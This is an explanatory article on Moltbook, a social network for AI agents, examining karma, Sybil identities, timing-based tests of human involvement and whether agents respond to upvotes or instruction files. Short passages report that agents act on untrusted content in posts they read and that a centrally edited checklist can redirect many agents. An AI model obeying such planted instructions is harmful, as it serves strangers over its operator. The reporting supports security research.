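# Social networks of AI agents as a stress test: incentives, reputation and proof of work

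## What is a social network for AI agents, and what does it test?

A social network for AI agents is an online forum where software posts, comments and votes while people mostly watch. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in late January 2026 and that Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy in March. Within weeks of opening, it had over two million registered accounts, though only a small fraction of them ever posted. Much of its interest for researchers is in whether the scores, ratings and small costs that people have long used to decide which strangers to trust online still work when one person can copy a participant at almost no cost. Moltbook uses some of these devices, and so do the public agent registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard on the Ethereum blockchain.

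### How an agent joins

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act without a person approving each step. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, by the computer scientist Cohney (2026), describes how the model outputs a command, the computer runs it and pastes the result into the conversation, and the model responds with another command, until the task is done. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it, or post on a forum, by running a command.

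Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs continuously on a user's machine and takes requests through messaging apps. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can direct it. The operator can write a short file describing how the agent should behave, which may range from a list of office chores to the outline of a new religion.

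Getting an agent onto Moltbook takes very little work. The software developer Willison (2026) went through the process in the site's first week, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The operator sends the agent a link to a text file, called the skill file, and asks it to follow the instructions there. The agent downloads this file and a few companion files, then registers an account. Registration takes a single request to Moltbook's server, with no password or other credential, according to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) in *Form Without Function*. The agent then sends its operator a link, and the operator claims the account by confirming an email address and posting on X.

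The agent keeps coming back because of OpenClaw's heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up at which it works through a list of recurring tasks. Moltbook's skill file includes an entry for the agent to add to that list. In the version that Willison copied out on 30 January, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a second file, the heartbeat checklist, from Moltbook's server, follow it, and note the time. On 5 February Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes. At each visit the agent looks at the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the site offers no payment or token for this. It does offer encouragement, such as a line in the files urging each agent to "be the friend who shows up."

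Moltbook's instruction files are the skill file, the heartbeat checklist and a later file of rules. Agents fetch the checklist at every visit, so whoever edits it can change the routine of a whole population of agents within hours. Willison immediately saw the danger of relying on the site's owner to stay honest and the server to stay secure. Moltbook's team revised the files several times in the first six weeks, and some revisions changed what agents did.

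### Communities, votes and karma

Moltbook's layout resembles Reddit's. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), whose dataset covers the site's first eight months, describes how it works. An agent writes a post in a topic-based community, called a submolt. Other agents vote the post up or down and reply to it, and replies can receive their own replies, so a discussion grows as a tree. The feed can rank posts by their vote score. Agents can also subscribe to communities and follow one another.

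Each agent has a running score called karma, which is meant to sum the approval its posts and comments receive. On Reddit, a score like this rewards people for contributing and gives strangers a rough idea of whom they are dealing with. Moltbook copied the score along with the rest of Reddit's design, but it is an empirical question whether the score serves either purpose when the voters are agents.

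Every new agent joins five default communities, and activity is very uneven across communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that by 9 March the general community, one of the five defaults, held 63.4% of all posts, while the median community had only two posts.

People can read Moltbook, but the site gives them no buttons for posting. This restriction is easy to get around, because agents post with ordinary commands and, as Cohney notes, nothing stops a person from typing them by hand. In late February Moltbook added a maths puzzle that an agent must solve before its post becomes visible. A language model can easily read the puzzle's garbled wording, which slows a person down, but a person can give the puzzle to a model. How much humans direct the posts is still disputed.

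### From launch to Meta

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook in the last days of January 2026, having built most of it with his own AI assistant. On 30 January the front page listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. Three days later the security firm Wiz published a review of the site. Gal Nagli, who leads Wiz's work on exposed systems, had obtained credentials that would let him pose as any agent, and he could rewrite any post. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours. Fortune (2026) also reported Nagli's observation that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. During the site's first days, then, an account's name and history did not guarantee who was using it, which matters for anyone using data from those days to study reputation.

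Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to acquire the site and that the team would join its Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The price was not disclosed. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were due to start on 16 March, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Meta seems to have been more interested in the accounts than in the conversation. In an internal post quoted by The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah credited the team with "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners." That description is generous, given that Wiz had gained access to the system five weeks earlier, but it does identify the asset as a list of which agent belongs to whom.

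Shah's post also promised existing users only temporary access, but as of December 2026 Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership, though it is much quieter. The most recent measurements, by De Marzo and colleagues, run to 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. A few tens of new agents become active each day. The site still receives roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments daily, so the remaining agents must average at least five posts a week each.

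Meta wants to build a larger network of the same general kind. In October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted "billions of Muses in a network at scale". Muse is Meta's own agent. Yildirim (2026) observed in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* that it is unclear what the Muses would do together.

### Why the head counts disagree

Published figures for Moltbook's population differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because they count different things. The largest are counts of registered agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reported over two million registered agents in February, and about 2.6 million in a comparison with other agent societies. Studies that count only active agents find far fewer.

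| What is counted | Number | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | about 2.6 million | February | Li and colleagues |
| Agents that wrote at least one post | 120,811 | to 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Agents that posted or commented | 184,909 | to 6 October | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Agents active in the busiest week | about 124,000 | launch period | De Marzo and colleagues |

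Registering an agent takes one request to a server, and in its early weeks Moltbook could not stop a script from sending thousands of them. Some duplicates were accidental. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early tour of the site, describes a popular post in which an agent admitted to registering a second account after forgetting the first. On 6 June, Moltbook's front page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, but humans had verified only 206,839 of them. About 185,000 have ever posted or commented, so most of the gap between registered and active accounts probably arises at the claiming step, which takes a person a few minutes. De Marzo and colleagues put the active share at 12% of registered accounts, using a total of 1.5 million, but it is closer to 6% of the June total.

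The number of people behind the agents is harder to determine. In early February, Wiz found about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 different X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all of them tied to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The data do not support that conclusion, because they show that agents rarely share an X account but not how many people hold the accounts. One person can open many X accounts, and 71% of these had a default picture and no biography.

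### The ideas under test

Five concepts recur in the research on agent networks, and all five are older than AI agents.

An incentive is anything that makes one action more beneficial than another to whoever is choosing. With agents, it could affect both the operator, who may earn money or attention from what the agent posts, and the model, whose next action may or may not change with the score it reads.

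Reputation is what others believe about a party because of its past conduct. A reputation system records that conduct and shows it to those deciding whom to trust. Seller ratings do this in an online marketplace, and karma is supposed to do it on Moltbook.

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence meant for many parties. For example, an operator might register a hundred agents and have them all upvote the same post.

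A costly signal is an act that credibly shows a quality because those who lack the quality would not find the act worthwhile. For example, a refrigerator maker can signal reliability by offering a long warranty, which costs the firm little if its refrigerators last but would ruin it if they broke.

Proof of work is easily checked evidence that a party has done a certain amount of computation. In a typical scheme, the party must find a number that, when a fixed formula scrambles it together with a message, gives a result starting with a long run of zeros. The party has to make a great many guesses to find such a number, which others can then check with one calculation.

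### What makes it a stress test

Engineers stress-test a structure by loading it beyond ordinary use to see which part fails. Moltbook puts an unusual load on trust mechanisms designed for people, though its founder did not intend the site as a stress test.

Some of the stress comes from open entry. Many human forums also let anyone register, but a person who wants to pass for fifty contributors has to write as much as fifty contributors would, and this labour has protected forums more than their rules have. An operator of AI agents can avoid it by copying an agent's files. The copy then posts by itself, and the operator pays only to run the model.

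A less familiar difficulty is that the agents resemble one another. A thousand people's approval of a post is informative because they judge it at least partly independently, but a thousand agents running on the same model with the same default settings may all be repeating one judgement, even if each has a different honest operator. It is uncertain how uniform the agents on Moltbook are. Astral Codex Ten took most of the early ones to be Anthropic's Claude. In the profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, Claude made up 89% of the models named, but only 1.5% of profiles named a model.

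The last condition is that nobody chose the population for an experiment. Operators came for their own reasons, wrote their own instructions and left when they lost interest. Earlier agent societies were mostly laboratory simulations. The best-known, Generative Agents, put 25 agents in a virtual town for a few days, and Project Sid had around a thousand. The researcher picks the model, writes the goals, decides what each agent remembers and can rerun the simulation with one detail changed. That control is very useful, but it also limits what can happen. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that simulated towns produce social behaviour partly because their designers supply the goals, memory and social context that encourage it.

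A simulation is also unlikely to contain problems its designer did not anticipate. De Marzo and colleagues had to discard 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. Those posts were 0.8% of the total but held about half of all the stored comments. Although this spam contaminates a study of conversation, it is among the more informative parts of the dataset for a study of trust, because no researcher had to script the attack.

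This realism makes causes hard to isolate. Moltbook's update of 25 February introduced its maths puzzle and also loosened its advice on following other agents, so either could explain a change in behaviour after that date. Researchers also disagree about what the agents can remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no memory between sessions, whereas Li and colleagues list agent-level memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent societies. The heartbeat instruction requires an agent to store at least the time of its last visit. Beyond that, memory probably varies from operator to operator, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter would set and record it.

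## How much of the behaviour comes from the agents themselves?

To tell whether agents on Moltbook respond to incentives, we first have to know who wrote the posts. There are at least four possibilities. An agent may have written a post at one of its heartbeats without being asked. Its operator may have ordered the post. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an operator can dictate the exact wording and the agent will publish it at once. A script containing no language model may have sent a stock text to Moltbook's server, or a person may have typed the command to submit the post.

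Posts that an agent wrote unprompted, that its operator ordered, or that a script sent can look identical, but they are evidence of different things. Suppose posts promoting a cryptocurrency multiply after one of them gets many upvotes. If agents wrote the new posts unprompted, the votes may have influenced the models. If operators ordered them, the episode shows only that people want attention and money. If a script sent them, its author may never have looked at the votes.

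People influence even unprompted posts. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls this "delegated agency", because the software carries out the instructions in its operator's files. Strangers have some influence too. Zenity Labs found that agents act on untrusted content in the posts they read. Calling a post "autonomous" here can therefore mean little more than that nobody asked for that particular post.

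### Timing as a fingerprint

Posting times offer one way to separate these cases. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) reasoned that an agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent prompted by a person should post at irregular ones. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Dividing by the mean puts frequent and infrequent posters on the same scale.

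For example, take two accounts that each post six times in 20 hours, with these gaps in hours:

- Account A: 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8
- Account B: 0.1, 0.3, 13.0, 0.6, 6.0

Both accounts have a mean gap of 4 hours. Account A's gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.14 hours, so its coefficient of variation is 0.04. Account B's have a standard deviation of about 5 hours, so its coefficient is 1.25. Li would class A as autonomous and B as human-influenced.

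Li collected 226,938 posts by Moltbook's agents, up to 10 February, and calculated the coefficient for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Li excluded comments, which an agent may write immediately after a mention, and gaps of under a second, which Li treated as duplicate submissions.

| Coefficient of variation | Agents | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | autonomous |
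| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | human-influenced |
| above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | human-influenced |

On this reading, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced, but these shares depend heavily on how they are measured. In the paper's first version, five days earlier, Li put them at 26.5% and 36.8%. That version covered fewer days and accepted agents with only three posts. Li attributes the change mainly to the later version's longer period and its exclusion of comments.

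### Does irregular mean human?

The coefficient measures only timing, so inferring human involvement from irregularity requires other evidence, and the first version offered some. The share of agents belonging to X accounts with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular to 28.5% among the most irregular, and a score for promotional and otherwise suspicious content roughly doubled. Li argued that these relationships would not appear if the timing measure captured only random variation.

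In the larger dataset, neither content nor ownership was still significantly associated with timing. The strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li now concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That is possible, and the second content measure was cruder and based on set phrases, so it may have missed something. But by the first version's reasoning, the lack of association would also be expected if irregular gaps had little to do with people.

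Li's main remaining evidence comes from Moltbook's shutdown on 31 January because of a security flaw. When the site came back, operators had to reconnect their agents with new credentials. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular gaps, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-operated accounts returned first, but I would not put much weight on this.

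The 36.9% matches the first version's overall share, not the revised 54.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed first, and classes 47.9% of accounts in the days after the restart as autonomous. The dates also contain an error, because Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours but gives a start and end 68 hours apart. A restart on 2 February would fit the 44 hours and the data in *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), which counted 7,899 posts on that day. If the restart was on that date, Li's "first six hours" began a day late. In any case, the reset required every operator to act, so the order of return may only show which operators were paying attention.

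### Where the viral posts came from

Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous by finding the earliest post or comment that contained certain keywords. Cryptocurrency promotion, the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism and talk of consciousness all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the unclear range, with a coefficient of 0.88. The first accounts to mention secret languages or use the phrase "my human" had posted too little to classify.

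Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only 15.3% of the classified agents were clearly autonomous. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847 to the fourth power), so chance alone could explain the result.

The revised paper adds that the themes faded after the restart. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li takes as a sign that it had depended on people. But topics also fade without a shutdown. Price and colleagues found that religious language fell from 14.3% of posts on 29 January to 3.5% on 8 February, while talk of hackathons and cryptocurrency grew. Li more convincingly attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

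The evidence of human involvement is better for some of the screenshots that spread outside the site. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

### Scripts are irregular too

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a similar measure to the 100 most active agents that were still running in early March, and found that 99 were irregular. Of 545,833 gaps between actions, 142,573 were shorter than a second. The busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, which is faster than any person types. They concluded that the accounts were running scripts that sent actions in batches and then paused, which is nearly the opposite of Li's conclusion.

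They also tested whether the agents might be reacting independently to posts that arrived at random. If so, the gaps would follow an exponential distribution, which has a coefficient of variation of 1. The real gaps bunched much more tightly near zero. Pooling 100 agents that work at different speeds would cause some bunching by itself, but it could not explain the busiest account's median gap.

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked only at the busiest accounts, and they included comments and very short gaps, both of which Li had removed. Their result shows that an irregular account can be fully automated, but because of these differences it does not show that most of Li's irregular accounts were scripts.

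Very short gaps between comments don't rule out a language model. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of individual Moltbook agents, reports that one of them, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, 19% of them within a second of the previous one. Two comments of over 700 characters each arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. Yet when another account falsely announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with it, eudaemon_0 posted a specific denial six minutes later. A program could produce such short gaps by having a language model write several replies and then submitting them together.

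Ordinary agents have many other reasons to be irregular. *Autoreflection* lists early wake-ups triggered by mentions, retries after an agent hits a rate limit, a laptop shutting down and an operator running out of paid model usage. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their own agents to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes. They had to restart some sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, and ended up with about 400 sessions per agent in a week instead of the 504 expected from an unbroken schedule.

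An unprompted agent can easily fail Li's test. The heartbeat schedules visits, not posts, and the checklist that Zenity Labs examined included an instruction to post when the agent had something to share. If an agent posts at each visit with probability *p*, independently of earlier visits, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at a quarter of its visits therefore scores 0.87. To score below 0.5 and count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them.

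Interruptions can make the score much higher. An agent that posts 16 times a day, every half hour while its operator's laptop is open, and then goes silent for 16.5 hours scores about 2.6, which puts it in Li's most "human" class. Moltbook also cut the heartbeat interval from four hours to 30 minutes in the middle of the period Li's data covers, which could also raise scores. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for five days on each schedule would score about 1.2.

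Accounts that post at regular intervals are also ambiguous. Li's autonomous agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour heartbeat allows only six visits a day. Some may have used a shorter interval, but a script on a timer would produce the same pattern, as would an agent whose operator had scheduled posts with fixed wording.

| Source of the posts | Regular gaps if... | Irregular gaps if... |
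|---|---|---|
| Unprompted agent | it posts at nearly every visit | it skips visits, answers mentions or goes offline |
| Agent under orders | the operator schedules the orders | the operator gives orders at will |
| Script | it runs on a timer | it sends batches |
| Person typing commands | the person keeps to a strict timetable | the person posts at will |

Timing is thus good evidence of automation when an account keeps a strict schedule day and night, or acts faster than a person could. It can also reveal coordination. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. These made up 32% of all comments collected up to that date. When two or more of the four accounts commented on the same post, the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds. 10a Labs also found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. Timing cannot show who chose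 the words, or whether an account with irregular timing belongs to a person, a script or an agent running on an unreliable laptop.

Li had to leave 82% of authors out of the analysis because they had posted fewer than five times. Price and colleagues found that 46.3% of accounts acted only once, and that the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. They do not classify accounts as human, agentic or scripted, because this cannot be determined from public traces. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, takes the same position.

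### How many agents does each operator run?

*Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's account of the security flaw it discovered, reports an average of 88 agents per owner. The average includes every registered agent, so a few people with registration scripts may account for most of the total. It is better evidence of how easy registration was than of how many agents a typical operator ran.

Among agents that had posted or commented by 5 February, Li found 18,651 owner accounts for 22,020 agents, or about 1.2 agents each. This counts a person with several X accounts as several owners, and 31% of the owner accounts had no followers. The agents' names suggest that more of them may have shared an owner. Li found 1,448 groups of three or more agents whose names differed only by a number or a common ending such as "bot", and these groups contained 31% of the agents. The largest had 167 members, all called "coalition_node"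 plus a suffix. Some groups may have had more than one operator, since 125 agents had names based on "Gpt", which many people could have chosen independently. Investigators can search a public blockchain for accounts with a common source of funds, but Moltbook has no such record.

### What the exposed database allowed

Wiz could pose as any agent because the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not switched on those restrictions, so anyone with the key could read and change every table. The tables held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and private messages from 4,060 conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services.

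Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the most sensitive tables within two hours, but outsiders could still edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. The last fix came at 01:00 on 1 February. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently, so it was not especially hard to discover.

The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency and hostility to humans all date from 28 to 30 January, before the fixes. The account names on them are therefore weak evidence of who wrote them, though Wiz does not report that anyone used the flaw to forge posts. Wiz also questions the integrity of votes and karma from this period, so the very high scores of some early accounts may be unreliable.

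## Do agents respond to upvotes or to instructions?

Moltbook can steer its agents through votes and karma, which reward them for what they have already posted, and through instruction files, which set out what to do next. One large study concludes that agents respond strongly to votes, and another that their behaviour mostly follows the instruction files. Both studies compare behaviour before and after an event, but the site changed a great deal from week to week, so other changes at the time may have affected the results.

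### The case for upvotes

For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public collections of Moltbook data into a record of 148,335 agents, covering 27 January to 28 February. They found each agent's highest-scoring post (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated it as the agent's peak reward, then looked at how much the agent posted afterwards and about what.

Feng and colleagues measured volume with the output shift ratio, *r*, the number of posts after the peak divided by the agent's total posts. An agent with ten posts whose fourth did best has an *r* of 0.6. They read any value above 0.5 as a sign that the agent posted more actively after its reward. They ranked about 45,000 agents by karma and took a moving average of *r* over 100 agents at a time. The average fell from about 60% among the agents with the most karma to about 35% at the middle of the ranking, where agents had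 a karma of 5. Below that point it varied too much to show a trend. They concluded that upvotes make agents post more, and that the effect is strongest for agents with high karma.

For content, Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts with its persona, the description in its profile. They converted both texts into lists of numbers with a small language model and used the similarity between the lists to measure how close the texts were in meaning. The test covered 9,214 agents with at least three posts and a description of at least 50 characters. After the peak, 71% of these agents wrote posts less like their persona than before, and mean similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers attribute this drift to the reward.

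### What chance would produce

Even if votes had no effect, *r* would vary with the number of posts. Suppose an agent writes *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the peak. If the peak is post number *k*, then *n* − *k* posts come after it, and averaging (*n* − *k*)/*n* over all values of *k* gives an expected *r* of (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 0.33 for three posts, 0.43 for seven (the average in the dataset) and 0.45 for ten. The expected value approaches 0.5 as *n* grows but stays below it, because the peak post is not counted among the posts after it.

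The 35% in the middle of the ranking is about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts. If agents with more karma had posted more, that would also explain some of the rise towards the top. Feng and colleagues note that the agents with the least karma had posted very little.

The growth of the site might explain an average of 60%, though post counts cannot. Early posts had much less competition in the feed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 90.1% of posts received a comment in the week before 5 February, compared with 32.0% in the week after. If an agent wrote ten posts before the feed filled up and ten afterwards, and each early post was three times as likely as a late one to be its best, its expected *r* would be exactly 0.60 even if it did not respond to votes at all. Comments are not votes, so the true advantage of early posts could be smaller or larger, but it doesn't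 need to be extreme to produce the published figure.

A simpler problem is that the ratio counts posts without measuring how quickly they came. An agent that posts once a day for ten days and gets its highest score on the third day has an *r* of 0.7 without changing its pace. The count also starts when the agent publishes the peak post, before anybody has voted on it. Since the only requirement for a peak was a score above zero, a "high-upvote event" could be a single upvote.

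### Personas fade anyway

The drift away from personas faces a similar objection. In a separate analysis, Feng and colleagues followed agents that stayed active for at least a week and found that their similarity to their personas fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, regardless of votes. New agents may start by introducing themselves and then run out of things to say about themselves.

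These figures understate the general decline, because each is an average over everything the agent had written up to that day. If an agent wrote the same amount every day and its similarity fell in a straight line, an average of 0.476 over the week would mean that its posts and comments on the seventh day scored about 0.443. That is a 13% drop, half the 26% drop that Feng and colleagues found around the peak.

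These figures shouldn't be subtracted from each other, though, because the two analyses cover different agents and different content. The weekly figures include comments, while the peak figures cover only posts. The peak figures are also oddly low. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.491, well above both 0.345 and 0.256. One possible reason is that 57.2% of all posts in the dataset were short, machine-readable commands for trading a token called mbc-20, which would resemble hardly any agent's persona. Feng and colleagues do not mention removing these posts from the drift test. An agent that chatted in early February and began posting these commands on the 9th would show a large drift even if nobody had upvoted it.

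A fairly easy check would be to repeat both calculations around a random post by each agent instead of its best one. If posting and drift looked much the same, the peak would have had little to do with either.

### Did agents move towards what scored well?

Li and colleagues ran a test with this kind of control. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. Then they checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the top three, and further from the bottom three, than the original ten were. To estimate the effect of chance, they shuffled the scores among the original ten posts and repeated the calculation. Shuffling doesn't change the posts or their order, so any drift unrelated to the scores affects both calculations equally.

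The real scores predicted the next posts no better than the shuffled scores did. The result was the same when Li and colleagues compared the wording of the posts instead of their meaning. They concluded that agents do not adapt what they write to community feedback.

This test could have missed a modest effect. It requires at least 20 posts from an agent, which excludes most agents, and the data end on 8 February. More than half of posts on Moltbook receive no upvotes, so scores are often tied, and picking the "top three" out of ten posts with nearly equal scores is partly arbitrary. The test also does not cover how often agents post.

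Even so, Li and colleagues' result is better evidence than the persona result. They checked whether agents' posts came to resemble the ones that did well, which should happen if agents are learning from votes. A drift away from the persona could go in any direction, including towards posts that nobody likes.

### The missing experiment

A randomised experiment could establish whether upvotes change what agents do. Researchers would upvote a random selection of new posts, leave the rest alone, and compare what the agents who wrote them did over the following days. Because the selection is random, both groups of agents would on average have the same number of earlier posts and face the same crowded feed. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial on posts written by agents.

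Researchers have tested the effect of upvotes on people. *Good Question!* (2026) describes a 121-day trial in 2022 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers planned to give one anonymous upvote to each of 4,800 new questions and two to each of another 4,800, with 24,000 questions as controls. Several months later, they deleted the accounts they had voted from, which also removed the votes.

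On Moltbook, this design would leave it unclear whether the poster was reacting to the upvote or to comments, since an upvoted post may rank higher in the feed and attract more of them. Votes can also attract other votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues in which a single upvote on a human site made further upvotes 32% more likely. Researchers who ran their own agents could avoid both problems by changing only the score that the agent reads, not the post's real score. They could also hide the score from the agents' operators to rule out any human reaction.

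If upvotes had no effect on agents, that would not necessarily set them apart from people. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave symbolic awards to Reddit users. They praised some recipients for their logic, sensitivity or integrity, and told others they had won a lottery. The awards encouraged users to talk to each other directly, but Oda and colleagues concluded that people may be fairly resilient to such simple attempts to steer them.

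The closest experiment on agents tested how recommendation counts affect those that read content, rather than those that write it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 168,480 agents, running on 13 different models, choose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had. For all 13 models, seeing the counts changed which songs the population favoured, and separate runs of the same model produced different hits. The effect was weaker in more capable models. In GPT-5, it was close to the effect found in a well-known experiment on people, although that experiment used a different set of songs, and participants listened to them and chose which to download.

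A number in an agent's context can therefore change its next choice. But these agents were judging other people's songs, so the experiment does not show that an agent would write differently because its own work had scored well.

How a trial presents the score could matter a lot. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier study in which language models followed the majority after reading how many of their peers had chosen each answer. When the models instead had to infer their peers' views from a discussion, they followed the majority less, and in some set-ups the effect disappeared. The paper's explanation is that leading models recognise the classic experiment and give the expected response. Moltbook shows agents explicit scores, so including them in a trial would be realistic, but they should appear where the site normally puts them.

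### The case for instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to recover 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files saved between 30 January and 5 March. They compared successive copies and found six changes. For each change, they measured activity in the seven days before and the seven days after (four days after for the last change). The changes, apart from the verification puzzles of 25 February, were as follows.

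| Change | Date (2026) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | 31 January | – | no visible effect |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of four hours | 5 February | 90.1% of posts received a comment | 32.0% |
| Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | 8 February | 32.91 actions on the first day | 3.96 |
| No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | 14 February | 24,055 crypto posts a day there | 4,167 |
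| New heartbeat checklist | about 1 March | 33,868 posts a day on the whole site | 17,616 |

Some of these drops are very large, but the files may not have caused all of them. Each change applied to the whole site, so there was no comparison group, and several changes came so close together that their seven-day windows overlap.

**The comment limit.** Moltbook was only a few days old on 31 January and shut down around the same time because of its security flaw, so there was no normal week to compare with. The limit of 100 comments a day also probably wasn't working. The four spam accounts that Li identified averaged about 33,000 comments each, nearly all on 5 February, and an enforced limit would have stopped them almost immediately.

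After a faster heartbeat had agents visiting eight times as often, the share of posts with a comment fell sharply and the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds. More frequent visits should have had the opposite effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the number of posts grew faster than agents could comment on them. That is plausible, but the token craze also began in the week after the change. On 9 February, according to Feng and colleagues, agents published 356,389 token posts, 96% of the day's total.

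Agents probably didn't all switch to the new interval on 5 February either. An agent copies the interval into its own task list when it joins, so an older agent would keep visiting every four hours until it fetched the new skill file and updated its list. The *Moltbook* page on ClawHub, a directory of skills for OpenClaw agents, also offers an outdated copy of the file with the four-hour interval, which users have downloaded about 1,700 times.

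**The caps on new agents.** The new rules allowed an agent 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. Average first-day actions then fell by 88%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues present as a clear case of a rule changing behaviour overnight. The data on posts fits this less well. Average first-day posts only fell from 3.78 to 3.57, and the average could not be above 3 if every agent stayed within the limit. The server may have enforced a different rule. ClawHub's *moltbook*, a copy of the skill file from March, allows new agents one post every two hours, or up to 12 a day.

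Nearly all of the fall therefore came from comments. If actions are posts plus comments, the average new agent's first-day comments fell from about 29 to 0.4. A cap of 20 could greatly reduce the average if a few agents had been writing thousands of comments each. But the newcomers were also different. In the week after the change, 68,629 arrived amid the token craze, compared with 24,478 the week before. Many may have come only to post token commands and would not have commented under any rules.

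**The crypto filter.** Crypto posts fell by 83% after the filter was introduced, but posts on other subjects seem to have fallen almost as much. Crypto's share of posts in the general community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If these shares and the daily counts refer to the same posts, the community went from about 59,400 posts a day to 11,700, and its posts on other subjects fell by 79%. Had crypto posts also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. This suggests that the filter removed roughly a fifth of the crypto posts that would otherwise have appeared in its first week.

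It may have had a larger effect later. Crypto's share had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, then jumped to 53.1% the following week.

In March, Moltbook replaced an eight-step checklist with a four-step one. The new version put replies to comments on the agent's own posts first, asked agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Posts fell 48%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to that line.

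The timing makes this hard to confirm. They date the redesign to about 1 March but split their data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new file. If the earlier date is right, some of the "before" days came after the change. More importantly, posting had surged after 25 February, from 12,176 posts a day to 31,629. After the redesign it fell to 17,616 a day, still 45% above the level before the surge, so the drop could just be the surge ending.

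### Written rules and enforced rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard constraints but not to soft guidance. They say an agent ignores general advice such as "upvote good posts" until the advice becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

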